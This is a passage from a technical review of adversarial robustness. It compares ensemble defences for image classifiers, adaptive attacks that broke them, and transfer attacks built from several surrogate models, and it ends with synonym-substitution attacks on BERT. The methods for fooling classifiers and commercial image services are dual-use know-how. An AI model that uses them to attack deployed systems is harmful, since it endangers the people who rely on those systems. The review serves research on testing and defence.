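- **EMPIR** takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision. Its CIFAR-10 version has one ordinary network and two that store their weights in 4 bits and 2 bits.
- **DVERGE** trains each member to resist the other members' weaknesses.
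- **TRS** makes the gradients perpendicular and the members smooth, following the bound on transfer described earlier.

ADP's training loss, for members with outputs $f_1, \dots, f_N$, is

$$\sum_i L(f_i, y) - \alpha H - \beta V^2,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the combined output, $V$ is the volume spanned by the members' scores for the wrong labels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each reward. Both rewards depend only on the outputs at the training images. Neither measures how those outputs change when an attacker moves the image.

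*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each member of an ensemble on images that exploit the other members' weaknesses. The method starts from two training images, say a cat and a ship, and alters the ship slightly until an inner layer of one member responds as it does to the cat. The result still looks like a ship, but that member tends to call it a cat. The method then trains all the other members to call it a ship, and repeats this for every member.

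DVERGE works very well by its own measure, which is how rarely attacks transfer between ensemble members. In ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another. The share was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% for one pair of GAL members.

The ensemble also resisted transfer attacks from models outside it better than ADP and GAL did. The test counted an image as safe only if the ensemble labelled all 30 perturbed versions correctly. Adding members made the ensemble more robust, but Yang and colleagues concede that its white-box robustness remained "quite low".

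An ensemble can have low transfer between its members and still be weak against white-box attacks. In the earlier two-classifier example with a budget of 1.2, the strongest attack on either classifier alone does not fool the other, so transfer between them is zero, but the perturbation (0.849, 0.849) fools both. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, the attacker only has to push that average across the decision threshold.

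*TRS* compared these ensembles on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Ensemble | Robust accuracy, budget 0.01 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, gradient term only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, complete | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The version with only the gradient term kept 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient-sign step of 0.02, but 0% against PGD with a budget of 0.01. This supports the theoretical result that perpendicular gradients protect an ensemble only if its models are also smooth. TRS measures smoothness by searching the neighbourhood of each training image for the point with the largest gradients, and then reduces the gradients there. Reducing them only at the image itself left 15.7% accuracy at the 0.01 budget. Even the complete method lost most of its accuracy at 0.02, which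 is below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

### Adaptive re-tests

An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they re-tested, although most already came with an adaptive evaluation. Three were ensembles, including the one they considered the strongest ensemble defence.

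| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

ADP failed against a standard attack with larger steps and more iterations. The original test had used ten steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget each, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

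The original results gave some reason to doubt ADP's robustness. At a budget of 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network (30.4% to 27.8%), even though ADP was trained without perturbed images.

The error-correcting ensemble gives each label a code word of zeros and ones and trains each member to predict one digit. The ensemble picks the label whose code word is closest to the members' predictions, so a few wrong members should not change the answer. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 and took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence of real robustness. The attack must have been failing, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then be right on more than a tenth of a balanced ten-label test.

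Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a series of exponentials and logarithms between the members and the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed these operations and attacked the members' raw scores, using a loss based on the correct label's lead over the other labels. This reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong label separately, with five random starts for each label, reduced it to below 5%.

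The attack on EMPIR used the simplest stand-in for the vote, the average of the three members' probabilities, despite the known risk that the two can disagree. One hundred steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget below 0.1. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so EMPIR's true accuracy at 0.1 is also 1.5% or less, not 13.5%.

### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

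Adversarial training gives each member of an ensemble some robustness of its own. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tried to explain why an ensemble of adversarially trained networks should beat a single one. Their theorem concerns *ambiguous pairs*, which are pairs of inputs that lie close together but have different labels. Adversarial training makes these pairs hard to separate because it flattens the loss around each input.

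Deng and Mu assume that a network tends to be confident when it is right about one member of an ambiguous pair and less confident when it is wrong about the other. If one network gives the right label 0.8 and a second gives it 0.45, the average is 0.625 and the ensemble is right. Under this assumption and some limits on the networks' curvature and weights, they prove that an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors on ambiguous pairs than one network does on average, whether it averages their scores or takes the highest score for each label. The theorem covers errors on pairs already in the data and does not bound what an attacker can do to the ensemble.

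The iGAT training method attacks the whole ensemble with PGD and distributes the images among its members. Each image is most likely to go to the member that gives the right label the highest probability. With eight members, that member gets the image about half the time, the next best gets it about a quarter of the time, and the worst gets it once in 255 times. Each member therefore keeps improving where it is already relatively strong. When the ensemble misclassifies an image, an additional penalty lowers the highest score that any member gives.

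The table shows CIFAR-10 results for eight ResNet-20 networks with averaged outputs, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Original | With iGAT |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 40.4% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| CLDL (diversity in predictions and gradients) | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| SoE (the most confident member answers) | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| GAL | 36.8% | not tested |
| TRS | 9.1% | not tested |

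Deng and Mu report that iGAT improves accuracy under attack by up to 17%. This is a relative gain that matches ADP's rise from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD, which is less than 7 percentage points. Under AutoAttack most of the gains are small, and on CIFAR-100 iGAT made CLDL slightly worse. The rule for combining members' scores mattered more for some ensembles. Taking the highest score for each label instead of the average cut CLDL's accuracy from 37.0% to 15.3% and GAL's from 36.8% to 9.3%, presumably because one confidently wrong member can then decide the answer.

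ADP's 35.5% is hard to reconcile with the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues found at a third of the budget. The most likely explanation is that Deng and Mu's version included adversarial training, in which case most of its robustness would have come from that training rather than from the diversity term. The original DVERGE experiments also support this. Adding adversarial training to DVERGE gave higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transfer than adversarial training alone, but lower white-box accuracy at larger budgets. Yang and colleagues attribute this to diverse fragile features competing with robust features for the networks' limited capacity.

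#### Comparison with single networks

Ensemble defences have to compete with strong single networks. By 2022, RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, listed one with 65.9% robust accuracy and about 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Such results have also held up much better. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran 17 attacks instead of one on the top-ranked defences and lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

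The comparison is partly unfair because the leading networks are far larger than eight ResNet-20s combined. But the small ensembles don't clearly outperform small single networks either. At the same budget, the best of Deng and Mu's ensembles kept 40.4% accuracy, while the single adversarially trained ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests kept 42.4% with an eighth of the computation, though under a different attack.

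### One network as its own ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble inside a single network and needs no adversarial training. The defence makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several inner layers each produce logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

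1. Within each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's favourite label scores 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each label, return the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The network is designed so that no single layer can determine the answer by being extremely confident. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat", which is usually a property of truly robust models.

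Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, close to the originally reported figures. To test the original attack, they replaced the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, which showed that it was too weak.

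Their own attack added one remedy at a time.

| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that averages the layers, then applied to the real defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack improved most when CrossMax was replaced with a plain mean for computing the gradients. CrossMax had obscured the gradients that guide the attack, but the ensemble was still vulnerable. The results come from only 100 test images, but the drop in accuracy is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

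Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their attack, after Fort found a mistake in it. The first version measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage, so the total perturbation grew to as much as ten times the budget. The corrected attack saves the perturbed images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original photographs and the original defence.

*CARE* (2024), a review of ensemble defences for security applications, says it is unclear whether they make a system more robust. *AdROD* (2026) protects the object detectors of self-driving cars with an ensemble whose members differ both in their weights and in the functions they compute. An attack on stop-sign recognition succeeded 19.5% of the time against the full defence, 49.8% with only functional diversity and 61.3% with only weight diversity. The full defence was also the least accurate at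 detecting ordinary objects, scoring 0.42, compared with 0.48 for functional diversity alone and 0.54 for weight diversity alone. All three success rates come from one attack, SysAdv, so they are the same kind of evidence as the figures for ADP and EMPIR before those defences were re-tested.

### Training one model on other models' perturbations

A defender can also use several models during training and deploy only one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed this to repair a flaw in cheap adversarial training. (Later papers, such as *Learning from Peers* (2025), use the same name for adversarially training an ensemble.)

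Training on one-step perturbations takes much less computation than training on PGD, but the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step points in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network for ImageNet. Its error rate was only 26.6% under the one-step attack, but rose to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before following the gradient.

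Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own loss, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed images correctly. "Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tests this on Inception ResNet v2 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/256. For transfer, it reports the worst result from 20 attacks made on networks held out of training.

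| Training | Errors, clean images | Errors, white-box single step | Errors, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Own perturbations | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Own and other networks' perturbations | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The number of source networks had little effect on transfer error. For Inception v3, adding a third source network lowered the worst transfer error only from 34.0% to 33.4%, while the white-box single-step error rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the perturbations from the network being trained, not from the variety of the perturbations.

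This training did not protect against white-box attacks of more than one step, and a linear model illustrates why. Training a linear model to ignore pushes along the surrogates' weight vectors can simply make its own weight vector perpendicular to all of theirs. Attacks made on those surrogates then have no effect on it. But an attacker who knows the model can push inputs along the model's own weight vector, and the training does not reduce how much such a push changes the model's output.

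The defence protects against transfer attacks only as long as future attacks resemble those used in training. It came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images. By 2020 a better transfer method had cut the accuracy of the same Inception ResNet v2 model to 22%. In an update that year, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adversarial training with multi-step attacks had superseded their method against both transfer and white-box attacks.

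Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) chose the training surrogates by guessing what an attacker would use. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes their defence as adversarial training against a variety of publicly available models. This approach makes sense if most attackers download their surrogates, and it is less demanding than full white-box robustness. It does not account for attackers who train a private surrogate or obtain the defended model itself.

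*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) describes detectors of fake images trained on perturbations from several attacks and surrogates. Leaving out any one attack made the detectors easier to fool in every setting tested. Using varied surrogates did not fully make up for differences between the training and test data.

### Refusals and certificates

Diversity is more useful if the system is allowed to refuse to answer, for example by accepting a label only when all its members agree. In the two-classifier example, no perturbation within a budget of 1 fools both classifiers, so this rule stops every attack, whereas averaging the two can fail. With a budget of 1.2, the agreement rule fails too.

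Perdomo and Singer's best single perturbation fooled all five ImageNet networks on 64 of 100 images. A rule that answers only when all five networks agree would have refused or answered correctly on the other 36. It might also have refused some of the 64, since the networks may have given different wrong labels, but an attacker who knew the rule would try to make them all give the same wrong label, as He and colleagues did.

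If five members each err on 5% of clean images, independently of one another, a system that refuses whenever they disagree will refuse nearly 23% of clean images. An attacker can also cause refusals by fooling a single member, which may be enough if the aim is to stop a car from recognising a sign.

*Certified* defences prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The best-known is *randomised smoothing*, which asks one network about many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning label with probability $p > 1/2$, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

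$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ this radius is 0.64. The defender has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error, and each answer may take 1,000 runs of the network.

Certificates for separate members can also be combined into one for the ensemble. If the right label's lead over each rival provably stays above 2, 1 and −1 in three members, the average lead stays above 2/3, so the ensemble is provably safe even though the third member is not. This calculation assumes that one perturbation can reduce the lead as far as possible in all three members at once. That is less likely the more the members differ, so the certificate does not account for any robustness gained from diversity.

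## Transfer experiments with several surrogates

Experiments since 2016 show that fooling four known networks at once improves an attacker's odds of fooling a fifth, but does not guarantee it. The gain ranges from nothing to very large, depending largely on how closely the fifth network resembles the four and how large a perturbation the researchers allowed.

### The first leave-one-out tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five labelled correctly. They left out one network at a time, used the other four to make perturbations, and tested these on the omitted network. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives a label the attacker chose beforehand. For the targeted attacks, they chose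 labels far in meaning from the correct ones.

Their targeted objective averages the surrogates' probabilities for the chosen label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(t \mid x+\delta), \qquad w_k = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The attack had no explicit perturbation budget, so the step size and the limit of 100 steps determined how large the perturbation grew. In the experiment, the attack computed a separate update for each surrogate and added up the four, which does not exactly follow the gradient of this formula. The table compares the best single surrogate for each network with all four together, using the same optimiser.

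| Network left out | Untargeted, best single surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted attacks already transferred well from one surrogate, and against GoogLeNet, VGG-16 alone worked as well as all four surrogates together. Using several surrogates improved targeted attacks far more. However, three of the five networks are ResNets, so when the target was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were closely related to it. The targeted attack worked about half as often on VGG-16 as on the ResNets, and even less often on GoogLeNet.

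The perturbations exceeded the later limit of 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The root-mean-square change was about 17 for the untargeted ensemble attack, 30 for the targeted one and 23 for single surrogates. Larger perturbations made on one surrogate still rarely produced the chosen label, so the extra distortion doesn't explain the ensemble's gain in targeted attacks.

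Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, although their decision boundaries lined up well in a plane through one of the images. They suggested that the ensemble's gradient is therefore almost perpendicular to each member's, which would explain why single-step ensemble attacks did poorly. This overstates the problem for four models, because four perpendicular gradients of equal length average to a direction 60 degrees from each. A small step in that direction still changes each surrogate's loss half as much as a step of the same size along its own gradient.

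The researchers then tried their images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own set of labels and unknown models and training data. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on an ensemble of four networks. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. The researchers judged the labels by eye, and the ensemble images were also more distorted, so the number of surrogates may not account for the whole difference.

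### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

An ensemble attack can average the surrogates' probabilities, their logits or their losses. With two labels, averaging logits or probabilities gives the same gradients as for the combined ensembles described earlier, apart from a common factor. Averaging logits adds up the surrogates' gradients $\nabla m_k$ equally, while averaging probabilities first multiplies each by $p_k(1-p_k)$. Here $m_k$ is the right label's lead in surrogate $k$'s logits, and $p_k$ is the right label's probability. In an untargeted attack, averaging losses gives the gradient

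$$-\sum_k w_k (1-p_k)\,\nabla m_k.$$

Most attacks rescale the gradient or keep only its signs, so only the relative weights of the surrogates matter. The table gives these relative weights for three surrogates whose gradients $\nabla m_k$ have equal norm.

| Surrogate's probability for the right label | Share when averaging losses | Share when averaging probabilities | Share when averaging logits |
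|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 93% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 4% | 33% |

Averaging losses gives the most weight to the surrogate that the attack has already fooled. Averaging probabilities concentrates on the undecided one.

In a targeted attack, by contrast, averaging losses gives more weight to the surrogates that don't yet predict the chosen label. Averaging probabilities can give such a surrogate almost no weight. If three surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the loss of the average probability is only 0.30, while the average loss is 1.73.

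When there are many labels, averaging losses or probabilities also lets each surrogate push towards its own most likely wrong labels, while averaging logits makes all the surrogates push towards the same ones.

Dong and colleagues added the logit and loss versions in 2018. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that averaging logits worked best of the three. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack on an ensemble of surrogates had won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition. Entrants could not see the defences they faced, so the competition tested whether their attacks transferred. Its 1,000 images are still a standard test set.

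### Reducing disagreement between surrogates

Xiong and colleagues argue that plain averaging overfits to the surrogates because the surrogates' gradients differ widely. Their attack, SVRE, adapts a method for reducing random variation in neural network training.

1. Compute the average gradient $g$ of all the surrogates at the current image $x_t$, and make a working copy $\tilde x$ of the image.
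2. Pick one surrogate $k$ at random and compute
$$\tilde g = \nabla L_k(\tilde x) - \nabla L_k(x_t) + g.$$
3. Move the working copy along $\tilde g$, with momentum. Repeat steps 2 and 3 sixteen times.
4. Move the real image in the direction that the working copy's steps built up, then start again.

At the first inner step, the two gradients of surrogate $k$ cancel, leaving the average $g$. Later steps add to $g$ only the change in that surrogate's gradient since the first step, so features specific to that surrogate have less influence.

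The researchers tested SVRE on three Inception-type networks and a ResNet, leaving out one at a time, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255.

| Attack that SVRE modifies | Success on the network left out, plain averaging | Success, SVRE |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 62.8% | 79.0% |
| With momentum | 84.1% | 93.6% |
| With smoothed gradients and random resizing as well | 93.3% | 96.1% |
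| With five scaled copies of the image as well | 97.1% | 98.4% |

With four surrogates, SVRE needs nine times as many gradient computations as plain averaging. Xiong and colleagues show that taking more steps lowers the transfer success of plain averaging. Judging by the table, however, other additions to plain averaging may give most of SVRE's benefit with less computation. Plain averaging with smoothing and resizing came within 0.3 points of SVRE with momentum alone, using about a ninth of the computation. With five scaled copies, plain averaging beat SVRE without them, 97.1% to 96.1%, using roughly five ninths of the computation.

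The *common weakness attack* (CWA), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), looks for a region where every surrogate's loss is low and flat. (The attacker here minimises a loss that is low when the attack succeeds.) If $p_i$ is the nearest point where the loss of surrogate $i$ reaches a minimum, and the matrix $H_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves there, CWA aims to minimise

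$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big].$$

The second term is small if the surrogates' minima lie close together or if the loss is flat around them. In one dimension, the penalty at a point 0.5 away from a minimum is 1 if the curvature is 8, but only 0.25 if the curvature is 2. The hope is that an unseen model's minimum also lies nearby, so that in a flat region its loss stays low even if the point misses that minimum slightly. CWA uses separate steps to promote flatness and closeness because computing the full matrix for an image would be impractical.

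The attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* also seeks flat regions. The paper reports that this attack had the highest success rates of those it compared on six pairs of surrogates. Each pair was tested against only five targets, three of them adversarially trained.

### Adaptive weights and altered surrogates

AdaEA (2023) changes the surrogates' weights during the attack according to how much each contributes, and filters out parts of the gradient on which they disagree. SMER (2024) perturbs the image with one surrogate at a time and learns the weights by reinforcement learning. Attacks on models that process both images and text have since adopted adaptive weights too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) scores how similar the perturbed image is to the attacker's chosen image under each surrogate,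 and adjusts that surrogate's weight using the ratio between its last two scores.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, use a simpler rule for ensembles of vision transformers. If $L_i$ is the loss that the attack tries to raise on surrogate $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^b}{\sum_j (L_{\max}/L_j)^b},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the losses. Setting $b=0$ gives a plain average. For losses of 4 and 1, $b=1$ gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so most of the effort goes to the surrogate that resists. Cao and colleagues introduced the rule after seeing a plain average fool one surrogate almost every time while two others stayed below 80%.

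They also change the surrogates themselves, by randomly dropping parts of the attention layers, rescaling attention scores or mixing internal features. To choose how much randomness to add to a surrogate, they attack it and measure how well the attack transfers to the other surrogates. This is cross-validation with models in place of data, and it does not use the target. They report an average advantage of 15.3% over the best earlier attack on convolutional networks. That figure reflects the combined effect of the new weights, the altered surrogates and larger steps.

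*Ghost Networks* builds an ensemble of altered surrogates from one network by switching off random units and perturbing skip connections. The variants need no extra training, but they share the original's design and most of its weaknesses.

### Mixing convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks and vision transformers often rely on different parts of an image. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the areas that mattered most to a ResNet-18. This cut the accuracy of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but that of transformers by at most 10%.

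The NAMEA attack therefore computes two gradients. The first comes from the unmodified image. For the second, random noise replaces the areas that the current surrogate relies on most, so the gradient has to come from the rest of the image. The attack then adds the two, using the second only outside the replaced areas. Success fell by 9.2 points on average without the second gradient and by 7.4 without the first.

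Zou and colleagues used two small transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates and tested on 17 other networks, with a budget of 8/255. Every attack in the table also used momentum and random resizing.

| Attack | Nine transformers | Eight convolutional networks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 s |
| AdaEA | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 s |
| SVRE | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 s |
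| CWA | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.05 s |
| SMER | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 s |
| NAMEA | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 s |

SMER and NAMEA are far stronger here, but they take 23 and 30 times as long as plain averaging. CWA improves on plain averaging about half as much as SMER does and takes less than twice as long as plain averaging. The ranking also depends on the underlying attack. Without momentum or resizing, CWA fooled the convolutional networks less often (21.3%) than plain averaging did (27.6%).

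The researchers also submitted 100 images per attack to three commercial image services. NAMEA beat SMER by 3 to 5 points on each, but with so few images, that gap is too small to show which attack is better.

### The 2026 benchmark

In a 2026 review, Wang and colleagues tested eight ensemble attacks under the same settings, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as the surrogates. They concluded that ensemble attacks work better against convolutional networks and that their results vary more against transformers.

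The four convolutional networks in that comparison were the surrogates, so their scores don't measure transfer. Zou and colleagues' results are better evidence for the same conclusion. All their convolutional targets were unseen, and every attack in the table above did better on them than on transformers. The next table leaves out the surrogates and averages the review's results for the other targets.

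| Attack | Four transformers | Five defended systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Ghost Networks | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| LGV | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that equal weights are suboptimal and that AdaEA, SVRE, CWA and SMER outperform them. Three of those attacks are within about two points of plain averaging on both kinds of target, and CWA is clearly worse.

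Zou and colleagues found that SMER beat plain averaging by 22 points on transformers, while in this test the lead was less than one point. The two tests used different surrogates, budgets and underlying attacks, and it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

Ghost Networks had a success rate of only 51.6% on Inception-v3, compared with 99.5% for plain averaging, which suggests that all its variants came from ResNet-50. On the transformers, an ordinary momentum attack with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate averaged 22.8%, so the variants added only about two points.

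Variants of one model can still work well as surrogates. LGV collects several versions of a network by training it further at a high learning rate. MBA fine-tunes a network once to estimate a distribution over its parameters, then samples many surrogates from that distribution. MBA was the strongest of the eight attacks, so how an attacker generates variants seems to matter more than whether they come from the same network.

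Targeted attacks remain much harder. In the review's targeted test, plain averaging produced the chosen label on at least 98.9% of images for three of the convolutional networks, but on less than 1% for every transformer. MBA averaged 41% on the transformers. So the high targeted success in Liu and colleagues' original experiments doesn't extend to very different networks under a smaller budget.

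### More surrogates

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. The researchers made targeted perturbations on random selections of ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on seven other networks. For $T$ surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C.$$

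The slope $\alpha$ depends mainly on the target's design, and $C$ depends on the target, the chosen label and the settings. Each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, if a target went from 10% with one surrogate to 64% with 64, each of the six doublings would add 9 points, but the first would take only one extra network and the last would take 32. The rule must break down before success reaches 100%. With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which models were chosen.

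Using many surrogates also raised success against defended systems, by more than 20 points for adversarially trained networks and more than 30 for DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found that when the attacker could also query the target, success rose as the number of surrogates grew from 4 to 10 to 20.

The trend was clear only with attacks that reduce conflict between gradients, such as SVRE and CWA. An ordinary momentum attack improved more slowly. The researchers attribute this to gradients cancelling out until their average is close to zero and the attack stalls. A small average gradient can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum attack rescales every gradient and then keeps only the signs.

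The direction of the average gradient is a more likely problem. With 64 perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average lies 83 degrees from each, so a small step along it changes each surrogate's loss by only about an eighth as much as an equal step along that surrogate's own gradient. This may be why SVRE and CWA help with dozens of surrogates but barely beat plain averaging, or lose to it, with the benchmark's four.

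The paper's theorem doesn't explain the logarithmic trend. For surrogates drawn independently from one distribution, it gives a gap of about $D/2T$ between the attack's expected loss and the best possible loss, where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image and $T$ is the number of surrogates. For 64 surrogates and a 224-by-224 image, this gap is 1,176, while the measured losses were around 10 at most. The researchers acknowledge that their networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, don't meet the theorem's assumption of independence.

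### Better surrogates

A single fine-tuned surrogate can work better than several ordinary ones. In the 2026 review, the DRA attack used one ResNet-50, fine-tuned to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution. The attack averaged 82% on the four transformers, higher than every ensemble attack in the table above. The review advises against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker could combine them, for instance by fine-tuning every member of an ensemble this way.

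Adversarially trained networks can also make good surrogates. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one as surrogates against four ImageNet targets of different designs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | Success without random resizing | Success with random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

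Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image at each step by default. Resizing raised the success rate of attacks made with the ordinary surrogate by nearly 15 points and lowered that of attacks made with the robust one by about 10. As a possible mechanism, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing distorts the gradient by a similar amount in both cases, but also averages away noise that is substantial only in the ordinary network. The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100.

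The experiments tested only single surrogates. If the effect carries over to ensembles, an attacker who mixes ordinary and robust surrogates should resize the image only for the ordinary ones. Resizing it for all of them would then make a defence look stronger than it is.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found no consistent link between a model's robustness rank and how well attacks transferred when that model was the surrogate. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks, so a moderate link could exist for some of them.

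### Several weightings for text

An attack on a text classifier has to search for word substitutions because gradients can't directly change words. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms, using four of five classifiers as surrogates and the fifth as the target.

The attack uses four weightings of the surrogates rather than a single best one. It chooses them with a *determinantal point process*, a sampling method that tends to select vectors pointing in different directions. For each weighting, the attack makes the word replacements that most reduce the correct label's weighted lead. It changes too many words at first, then restores those that matter least until the text is within the allowed distance of the original. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how well they work after further small changes, which is a textual version of seeking a flat region.

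Against BERT, a widely used language model, it succeeded on 58.8% of news items, compared with 22.4% for HAWR, the stronger of two earlier ensemble attacks. Each attack could submit ten candidates and needed only one to succeed, so these rates aren't comparable with those for a single perturbed image.

Choosing the weightings carefully accounts for little of the gain on news items, since random weightings achieved 57.3%. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, random weightings achieved 89.7%, but the paper reports both 93.0% and 99.1% for the complete attack, so the size of the benefit on these reviews is uncertain.

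### Weaknesses in the comparisons

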